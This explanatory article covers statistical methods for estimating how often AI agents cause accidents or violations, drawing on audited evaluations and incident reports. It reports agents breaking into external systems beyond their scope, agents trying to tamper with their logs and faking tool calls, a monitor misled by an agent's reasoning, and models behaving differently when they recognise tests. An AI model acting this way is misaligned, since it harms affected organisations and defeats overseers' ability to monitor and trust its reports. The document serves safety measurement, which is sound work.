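Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alarm, and OpenAI connected the two only on 20 July.

Suppose a break-in leads to serious harm after 30 days on average, and that harm and detection each occur at a constant rate. The chance that harm comes before detection is then 21% if detection takes eight days on average, 64% if it takes 54 days, and 88% if it takes seven months. These percentages are too low for an agent that can delete a database in seconds.

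The true average gap between an incident and its discovery is probably longer than the recorded average, because the table leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered yet. It includes a June incident that somebody noticed within a week, but not one that goes undiscovered until next year. Statisticians call this truncation, as distinct from censoring, where the analyst knows that the case exists.

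Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging dangerous activity. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It made that estimate in hindsight, knowing what to look for, so the estimate doesn't show how quickly the monitoring would detect something new.

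The Australian case is the least certain of the three. Bouke classes it as an action that took effect outside the permitted scope, and gives it the highest grade of evidence. But Bouke also cites an article about the case that The Record published one day after the disclosure, with the headline "Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal". An agent may reach a portal without hacking it, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict. Leaving the case out changes the 20 out of 22 to 19 out of 21. The counts of 13 agents that continued and 6 impossible tasks stay the same, because Bouke marked the case as unknown on both questions. But the 54-day gap would lose most of its relevance if there had been no break-in to detect.

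### Testing a safeguard on an old transcript

Researchers can also use a recorded run to test safeguards that weren't active at the time. Anthropic used the transcripts of three incidents to test its auto-mode classifier and its monitor that reads transcripts afterwards.

| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Result of the later monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Missed the incident, flagged about 1% of actions |
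| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Caught it, flagged about 50% of the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught it, but only because the model had written about the harm |

The Mythos 5 result shows that an agent and its monitor can fail from a shared cause when the monitor reads the agent's reasoning. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to the same wrong conclusion. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and kept only the messages, actions and results, the share of flagged actions rose from 1% to about 50%.

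A safeguard that blocks 66% of actions may stop a different share of attacks. The agent would have reacted to the first block, so the rest of the recorded run no longer shows what would have happened. Anthropic therefore restarted the models from the point of the block. Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target. Anthropic ran only a few restarts, so the results are a rough guide, but this is the right experiment for estimating how much a safeguard would have helped.

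### What 102 evaluations leave out

Evaluations should be better sources than incident reports because researchers know how many runs they started. Bouke audited 102 evaluations in which an agent takes several steps and can break a rule, stop, cheat or run out of attempts.

| What the evaluation recorded | Evaluations, of 102 |
|---|---|
| An effect outside the permitted scope, or a broken specification | 87 |
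| Safe stopping as an outcome of its own | 26 |
| Both of these, each as an outcome of its own | 20 |
| At least some distinction between blocked and successful attempts | 23 |
| At least some step-by-step trajectories released | 26 |
| Running out of budget not separated from failure | 79 |
| Everything needed to estimate the full model | 0 |

The 79 includes evaluations that didn't mention the distinction, so some of those researchers may have the information in their files. Other entries also depended on judgement. Counting every partial or unclear case in the evaluations' favour would raise the number with safe stopping from 26 to 38 but leave the last row at zero.

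Xu and Wu's study of reasoning effort came closest. They released 840 trajectories, fixed the budget in advance, separated runs that exhausted it from failures and recorded blocked attempts, but they didn't record safe stops.

Even complete records would be hard to combine. The evaluations used 17 different units for an attempt, from a tool call to a minute, and 90 evaluations didn't report whether the agent knew its budget. A violation rate of 1% per tool call can't be averaged with one of 1% per minute, and a rate measured on agents that knew they had ten attempts may not apply to agents with a hundred.

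Safety rankings don't carry over well from one benchmark to another. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four benchmarks and measured how well the rankings agreed. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), which is consistent with chance. The benchmarks covered different dangers, such as harmful requests and hidden instructions, so a model could rank well on one and badly on another without either benchmark being wrong. An operator therefore can't use the violation rate for one kind of danger as the rate for the others.

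### Five runs with different endings

Merging exhausted budgets with failures matters because the outcome of a run that used up its budget is censored, meaning the run might have ended in any way if it had continued. Suppose an operator gives run B a budget of two attempts and the other four runs a budget of five.

| Run | Attempts made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Safe stop |
| B | 2 | Budget used up |
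| C | 3 | Violation |
| D | 4 | Completion |
| E | 5 | Budget used up |

The operator wants to know the chance of a violation within five attempts. One violation in five runs gives an estimate of 20%, but this assumes that B would have made another three attempts without a violation. Leaving out both censored runs gives one in three, or 33%, but discards E's five attempts without a violation.

The Aalen–Johansen estimator uses each run for as long as someone observed it. At each attempt, it multiplies the chance that a run gets that far by the share of the remaining runs that commit a violation there:

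F(K) = Σ S(t − 1) × (violations at attempt t) / (runs still going at attempt t), summed from t = 1 to K

Here S(t − 1) is the estimated chance that a run has not ended in any way before attempt t.

| Attempt | Runs still going | Chance of getting this far | Ending at this attempt | Added chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100% | Safe stop (A) | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 80% | None | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 80% | Violation (C) | 80% × 1/3 = 26.7% |
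| 4 | 2 | 53.3% | Completion (D) | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 26.7% | None | 0 |

Each run starts with a weight of 20%. When B drops out after two attempts, the estimator in effect divides B's weight equally among C, D and E, the runs still going. This raises C's weight, and with it the estimated chance of a violation, from 20% to 26.7%.

The better-known Kaplan–Meier estimator handles only one kind of event. If the operator used it for violations and treated safe stops and completions as censored, it would give 33%. That figure would estimate the risk of a violation if agents never finished or gave up, assuming run A would have faced the same danger as the others at attempt 3.

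Both estimators require the reason for censoring to be unrelated to the risk. A budget fixed beforehand meets this condition. If an engineer had ended run B because it seemed about to delete something, B would have been more dangerous than the runs that receive its weight, and the 26.7% estimate would be too low. In that case, the operator should record the intervention as a termination, a separate kind of ending, rather than as censoring.

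If all five runs had shared one budget, the estimator would have given the plain share of runs with a violation. Published rates at a fixed budget can therefore be correct for that budget. But if the operator had published only "one violation, one success, three failures", readers could not have recovered the rate at each attempt or predicted the effect of a longer run. Five runs are also too few for any estimator to give a precise rate. Even without censoring, one violation in five runs is compatible with a true rate from 4% to 62%.

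### Hazard rates from 84,540 trajectories

Two studies by the same three researchers have applied survival analysis to agents on a large scale. Both use a version of the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one sweet now or wait for two. At each of about 20 steps, the agent either waits or eats the marshmallow. Eating ends the run and earns one point, while waiting until the end earns two.

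To estimate the hazard rate, the researchers turn each trajectory into one row per step. An agent that eats at the third step supplies the rows 0, 0, 1, and one that never eats supplies only zeros. They then fit

ln( h / (1 − h) ) = αₜ + effects of the experimental conditions

where h is the chance of eating at this step for an agent that has waited so far. Because each step has its own αₜ, the rate can rise or fall freely over time. A condition with an odds ratio of 2 doubles h/(1 − h) at every step, which nearly doubles h itself when h is small.

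Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran 84,540 trajectories with eight models. Agents ate the marshmallow in 14,025 of them (16.6%). The published figure is 17.6%, which may be an average over experimental conditions of unequal size. By the published averages, 6.2% of agents ate the marshmallow at the first step, and the rest ate it at an average rate of about 0.7% per step after that.

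A constant rate clearly doesn't fit the combined data, but much of the early peak may come from mixing different agents. The prompts gave some agents a personality, and playing a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds of eating by 8.65. Agents that are likely to eat do so early, so the remaining agents are the more patient ones, just as hard tasks drop out of a mix and leave the easy ones.

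A mixture of agents with different constant rates can't explain every model's curve, because it can only produce a falling average. For two of the eight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, the rate had a second peak late in the run, so it must have risen for at least some of these agents. The prompts told the agents how much time had passed, so the rise could be a reaction to that information rather than an effect of a longer context.

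*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) reports 19,200 trajectories from a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The next table compares the estimated odds ratios.

| Condition | One model | Eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a child instead of an adult | 66.3 | 8.65 |
| Having to question oneself before acting, instead of being allowed to | 1.42 | 1.10 |
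| Not seeing what other agents do | 0.78 | 0.99 |

Hiding the other agents' choices made Gemini less likely to eat, but made no measurable difference across the eight models in the larger study. The two studies are probably not independent, because the larger one also includes this Gemini model and both report exactly 15 invalid trajectories.

These numbers shouldn't go into a risk calculation for real agents. Eating the marshmallow broke no rule, and most of the models were small or old. The task also had no safe way to stop early, so a run could end only when the agent ate the marshmallow or reached the last step. That made Kaplan–Meier curves appropriate here, but they wouldn't be for agents that can finish or give up at any time.

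*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies survival analysis to conversations. It treats a model's first wrong answer as the event and censors conversations that are still correct after eight turns. Across 36,951 turns with nine models, a sudden change of topic between prompts sharply raised the rate of wrong answers, while gradual drift seemed to lower it. The apparent effect of gradual drift may come from selection, since only conversations without an error last long enough to drift far.

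### Fields for a useful log

Bouke proposes estimating the competing-hazards model from a log with one row for every attempt, including those where nothing happens. The next table fills in most of the proposed fields for the invented database agent as it deletes the database rows.

| Field | Entry for the database agent | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Run, task, model and group of related runs | Run 17, customer records | Differences between tasks, dependence between runs |
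| Whether the task is possible within scope | Not while the connection is down | Completion rate |
| Budget, and whether the agent knows it | 400 tool calls, not disclosed | Censoring |
| Number of this attempt | 212 | How rates change during a run |
| Result of the attempt | Violation | Rate of each ending |
| Whether a forbidden attempt took effect | Yes | *a* and *b* separately |
| Whether the agent tried to stop, and whether that worked | No attempt | Willingness to stop |
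| What the monitor did | Observed only | Termination rate |
| What followed the violation | Agent noticed and restored the rows | Chance of repair |

Bouke has tested the software that analyses such logs only in a small trial, so nobody knows yet how well operators can fill in every field. The hardest field will often be whether the task is possible, and the operator should write a rule for judging this before seeing how the run ends.

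Estimating accidents requires more data than these fields provide. Measuring the time to repair requires clock times for the violation, its detection, the end of the repair and any harm. Measuring how often safeguards fail together requires every safeguard's verdict on every dangerous action. If a permission rule blocks a command before the reviewing model sees it, the operator can't tell from the log whether the model would have missed it. The operator can solve this by having every safeguard judge a copy of the command, even after one has blocked the original.

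Incident reports need fewer fields. Bouke asks developers to publish whether the task was possible, whether the agent could stop and tried to, what let the action through, how many agents took part and how they communicated, and the dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure.

The agent must not be able to change the log, so the harness should write the log itself and keep it on a system that the agent has no permission to reach. METR (2026) describes how agents in the Hugging Face incident looked for ways to tamper with their own transcripts and faked tool calls. OpenAI found no case in which such attempts altered the logs that its graders and monitors see.

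## Estimating accident rates when accidents are rare or unseen

An operator can keep such a log for months without recording an accident. Dividing zero accidents by the hours logged gives an estimated rate of zero, which is not credible. A clean record provides an upper limit on the accident rate, but the limit falls slowly as the hours add up.

### What a clean record proves

If accidents occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of T hours without one is e^(−λT). The 95% bound is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

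e^(−λT) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3/T

After 1,000 accident-free hours, the 95% upper confidence bound on the accident rate is 0.003 per hour. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty tests of this length would be accident-free. The probability that the true rate is below 0.003 is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how plausible low rates were before the test.

A 1% risk of an accident in a 40-hour run corresponds to a constant rate of −ln(0.99)/40, or about 0.00025 per hour. After T hours without an accident, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about 3/T, so bringing the bound down to this rate takes about 12,000 accident-free hours. Stricter limits require proportionally more hours.

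| Risk to rule out, per 40-hour run | Accident-free hours needed | Time with 100 agents running non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12,000 | 5 days |
| 0.1% | 120,000 | 50 days |
| 0.01% | 1.2 million | 500 days |
| One in a million | 120 million | 137 years |

A single accident during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/T, so supporting the 1% claim would then take about 19,000 hours. An agent also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. An agent with a true risk of 0.5% per run would complete 12,000 hours without an accident only 22% of the time, compared with 74% for an agent with a true risk of 0.1%.

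Counting whole runs gives nearly the same answer. If each run has a 1% risk of an accident, the chance of 299 clean runs is 0.99^299, or just under 5%, and 299 runs of 40 hours take 11,960 hours. This method doesn't assume a constant accident rate, because it counts only whether a run had an accident, not when. Twelve thousand clean one-hour runs are much weaker evidence about a 40-hour run, because none of them continues past the first hour. If the accident rate rises in proportion to the time since a run began, that record is compatible with a 33% risk in a 40-hour run.

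Both calculations assume that the runs are independent. An assessor who doubts this can't rule out that a clean record is due to a lucky streak. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that, in this case, confidence can eventually approach certainty if the record includes some failures, presumably because they show how strongly the outcomes cluster.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

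Some critical systems in civil aircraft have to stay below one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after t failure-free hours. The chance of getting through another s hours is

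t / (t + s)

which gives even odds of lasting as long again. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first see a billion. For an agent with 12,000 clean hours, the formula gives a 0.33% chance of an accident in the next 40-hour run. This is lower than 1% because it averages over all the rates that fit the record, whereas the 95% bound is near the upper end of them.

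In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to verify by testing that software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. Running one copy until its first failure would take over a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. If the failure rate changed during the mission, testing would take even longer, because testers would have to estimate the rate separately for each stage.

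Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of non-stop driving at 25 miles per hour. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries and crashes are far more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough.

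Ordinary agent accidents, such as deleted files, are more like crashes than deaths in this respect. Starting a hundred agents in sandboxes also costs much less than putting a hundred cars on the road.

Agent testers may also be able to save time by testing only the risky decisions. Butler and Finelli found that accelerated testing works for systems that receive few inputs and process each one quickly. The database agent made 14 risky calls in four active hours. At that rate, 299 runs with 40 active hours each would contain about 42,000 risky decisions. If an operator can restart the agent just before each decision and see its choice within a minute, the test takes 700 hours instead of 12,000. But it covers only decisions that somebody has recognised as risky, and the restarts must preserve the long contexts of real runs. After 20 years of faster computers, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) pointed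 out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that once very long simulated tests are feasible, doubts about the test set-up and the software that judges the results become more important.

### When prior knowledge helps

A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which describes how likely the assessor considers each possible accident rate before the test. The test record then updates these probabilities, but if it contains few or no accidents, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an observer who wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours but can test for only a thousand. The observer essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before testing begins.

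Zhao, Salako and colleagues reduce this problem with conservative Bayesian inference. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 80% confidence that the accident rate is at most a target ε. Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

Suppose the claim is that the rate is at most p, and the record is clean. The least favourable prior then puts the 80% exactly at ε and the other 20% just above p. Writing θ for the 80%, the confidence in the claim after T hours is

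θ e^(−εT) / ( θ e^(−εT) + (1 − θ) e^(−pT) )

In the next table, p is 0.00025 per hour, which gives a 1% risk in 40 hours, and ε is a tenth of p.

| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most ε | Clean hours needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 23,000 |
| 50% | 13,000 |
| 80% | 6,900 |
| 90% | 3,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

The prior in the last row already assumes the answer. An 80% or 90% prior can save thousands of hours, but it needs its own evidence. As evidence, Zhao and colleagues suggest simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, together with data on how often similar systems later proved sound. For an agent, such a subsystem could be a permission system that makes deletion impossible. A developer's good reputation is weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all *n* earlier projects succeeded and nothing else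 is known, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 83% after four successes.

Even a careful Bayesian calculation can go wrong if the record lacks detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides when to override a self-driving car. If the monitor's log counts wrong decisions without separating missed dangers from false alarms, assessors may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the log conservatively. For the same reason, a log of decisions by an AI agent's reviewer should record the two kinds of error separately.

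### Near misses and staged hazards

A near miss is a hazard that came close to causing harm, such as a dangerous command that only the last safeguard stopped. Suppose ten such commands reached the last safeguard in 1,000 hours and it blocked them all. If separate tests show that it misses 11% of comparable commands, the estimated accident rate is 0.01 × 0.11 = 0.0011 per hour, or a 4.3% risk over 40 hours. The 1,000 hours without an accident would, on their own, be compatible with any 40-hour risk from zero to 11%.

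Trends in near misses are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on the trend in disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from a self-driving car. Disengagements may fall because the car drives better or because the driver notices fewer of its mistakes. Likewise, a classifier may block fewer of an agent's commands because the agent has become safer or because the classifier misses a larger share of the dangerous ones.

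An operator can also create hazards on purpose and correct for their frequency afterwards. Suppose that losing the database connection is the only danger and happens in one of every 50 real runs. To show that fewer than 0.1% of runs end in an accident, the operator could observe 2,995 ordinary runs without one, or cut the connection in 59 test runs. If all 59 end without an accident, the risk after a lost connection is below 5% with 95% confidence, so the risk per real run is below a fiftieth of that, or 0.1%. The one-in-50 frequency still has to come from real logs, and the test can't detect dangers that nobody thought to stage.

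### Sampling from a less safe model

Some accidents are rare because the model itself seldom makes the dangerous choice, perhaps once in ten thousand responses to the same prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

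To estimate such probabilities with fewer attempts, Angell and colleagues create an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations. They sample answers from this version and give each harmful one the weight

w = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

The average weight, with harmless answers counted as zero, estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer. For instance, if the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives it once in ten, each occurrence has a weight of one thousandth. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

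The estimates depended heavily on wording. For one request to the model Phi-4, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for a single prompt therefore does not reliably predict how a model will behave in use.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the altered model to produce the rare event more often, while limiting how far it departs from the original. They tested over 300 events, some with a probability of one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. The events were simple and had known probabilities, and the larger of the two models tested had only about 2.6 billion parameters.

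Importance sampling is much harder for long agent runs, because the weight of a run is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. If the ratio is 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens, the weight is about 21,000. A few runs with very large weights can then dominate the estimate. The estimate can also be far too low if the altered model rarely fails in the way the original would. For now, importance sampling seems better suited to single risky decisions than to overnight runs.

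### Forecasting from the worst cases

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict the risk in a large number of requests from a much smaller test. For each request, they estimate the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour. These chances vary widely, and much of the risk often comes from the few highest. Let Q(n) be the level that only one request in *n* exceeds. For large *n*, they expect

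ln(−ln Q(n)) = c − d ln n

where *c* and *d* are constants. They fit this straight line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it.

Suppose that one request in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million (1 in 10⁶) chance of a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 (1 in 10⁴) chance. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when *n* grows tenfold. If it shrinks by a third again with each of the next two tenfold increases, it will be about 2.7 and then 1.8. The worst request in 10,000 should then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

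To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 72% were across all test sizes. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

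In another experiment, closer to agent behaviour, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under different instructions about its role. Forecasts of its highest chance of choosing the bad action were off by 5 percentage points on average. But multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what a model does with real tools.

Angell and colleagues have since removed one weakness by estimating the chance of any harmful answer instead of the chance of one fixed sentence. Using 30% of 7,725 reworded requests, they accurately predicted how bad the worst cases would be in the rest. Applying this approach to agents would mean replacing requests with assignments and running each one many times. An error of a factor of ten may be acceptable for ordinary accidents, since adding one independent safeguard that misses a tenth of hazards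 would make up for it.

### When tests differ from use

All these estimates apply to a particular agent doing a particular mix of work. An update can make the record obsolete because there is no limit to how much a bad fix can increase the failure rate, as Littlewood and Strigini point out. A developer that releases an update every month would need about 17 agents working non-stop to collect 12,000 hours on each version. Zhao and colleagues let assessors carry over part of the old record if they can justify some confidence that the new version is at least as safe. That confidence has to come from knowledge of what changed, because the old version's hours provide little evidence for it.

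A change of tasks can be just as serious. Suppose that 12,000 accident-free test hours include only 120 hours of work on live databases. The upper bound for database work is then 3/120 = 0.025 accidents per hour, which allows a risk of up to 63% in 40 hours. An operator who moves the agent to full-time database work can't rely on the 1% figure. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues are also limited by the assumption that future requests resemble those in the test.

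Models that recognise a test create a bias that more testing doesn't remove. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, which happens in a share *r* of the test hours, but never mistakes real work for a test. Only the remaining hours provide evidence about real work, so the bound becomes

3 / ((1 − r)T)

If the model recognises 90% of 12,000 test hours as tests, the bound on the 40-hour risk rises from 1% to 9.5%. The true bound may be higher, because a test is probably easiest to recognise when it offers a suspiciously convenient chance to break a rule. Excluding runs in which the model mentions a test helps only if the model mentions every test it suspects.

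Tests can also overstate the danger of ordinary work if the model recognises them and takes more risks when it believes that nothing is real. Such a model would be especially dangerous in real situations that look like tests. Claude Mythos 5, for instance, attacked a real organisation after repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Operators can estimate the effect of this belief by comparing otherwise identical runs with and without it, but the size of the effect may change with every new model.

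### Harm without a failed part

A clean record provides almost no evidence about the rate of catastrophic loss of control. Three years without a catastrophe would only rule out a rate above one per year even if the systems had stayed the same, and they have changed greatly. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) argues that the usual way of calculating such a risk fails at every stage. There is no precedent from which to estimate a rate and no agreed list of steps that lead to the catastrophe. Tests of what models are inclined to do are too immature to supply the missing probabilities.

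They also object to models that trace every accident to a failed component. Suppose the harness pauses the database agent whenever the engineer answers "stop" on the phone. The phone, the harness and the engineer may all work as intended, but the agent can still delete every row before the engineer reads the message. The harm comes from the timing, so there is no miss probability to measure.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such problems. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each process, the actions each controller can take, and the feedback it uses. Next, they look for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances and work out how each could come about. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*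 (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) stresses that an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard.

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They found that a 30-minute delay in monitoring may be too long given how fast agents act. The documents specify who can expand an agent's deployment, but not who can restrict it or pause the agent. These gaps are in the published rules, and the companies may have filled them internally.

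Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts using STPA could draw a different diagram from the same documents and find different hazards. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so a company with fifty findings still has to decide which to fix first. Barrett and colleagues consider it an open question whether their framework can be applied to AI far more capable than today's.

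### What numbers can still do

Engineers disagreed about whether to assign probabilities to design faults before AI agents existed. Littlewood and Strigini report that some respected engineers consider such probabilities a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that even a choice between two safety practices depends on which leads to fewer accidents, so it involves probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down. They also see a benefit in calculations that show there is little reason for confidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, adds that where reliability can be quantified, engineers who only follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

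We can also rank safeguards quantitatively when the hazard rate λ is unknown. Whatever λ is, a new layer that misses 10% of the remaining hazards results in a fifth as many accidents as one that misses 50%. The same ratio applies to catastrophes only if the layers stop catastrophic hazards as reliably as the tested ones, which is doubtful if a capable agent is trying to get past them.

There is a strong case for estimating the rates of ordinary accidents numerically, because operators can collect data over thousands of hours of operation, stage common hazards and correct their estimates as accidents occur. STPA is still useful for these accidents, mainly for finding hazards to include in the calculation.

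For catastrophes, STPA is the better starting point because it can reveal missing controls without data on past failures. An estimate of the total probability of catastrophe would mostly reflect experts' guesses. Running those guesses through a simulation can produce a misleadingly narrow range, because errors that the experts share don't cancel out. Neither STPA nor a probability estimate can currently show that the risk is acceptably low.

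Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the wider system so that its safety doesn't depend on extremely reliable software. British guidelines for nuclear plants took this approach by not allowing anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. The equivalent for an agent is to withhold any access that would be acceptable only if the agent's accident rate were lower than anyone can demonstrate.
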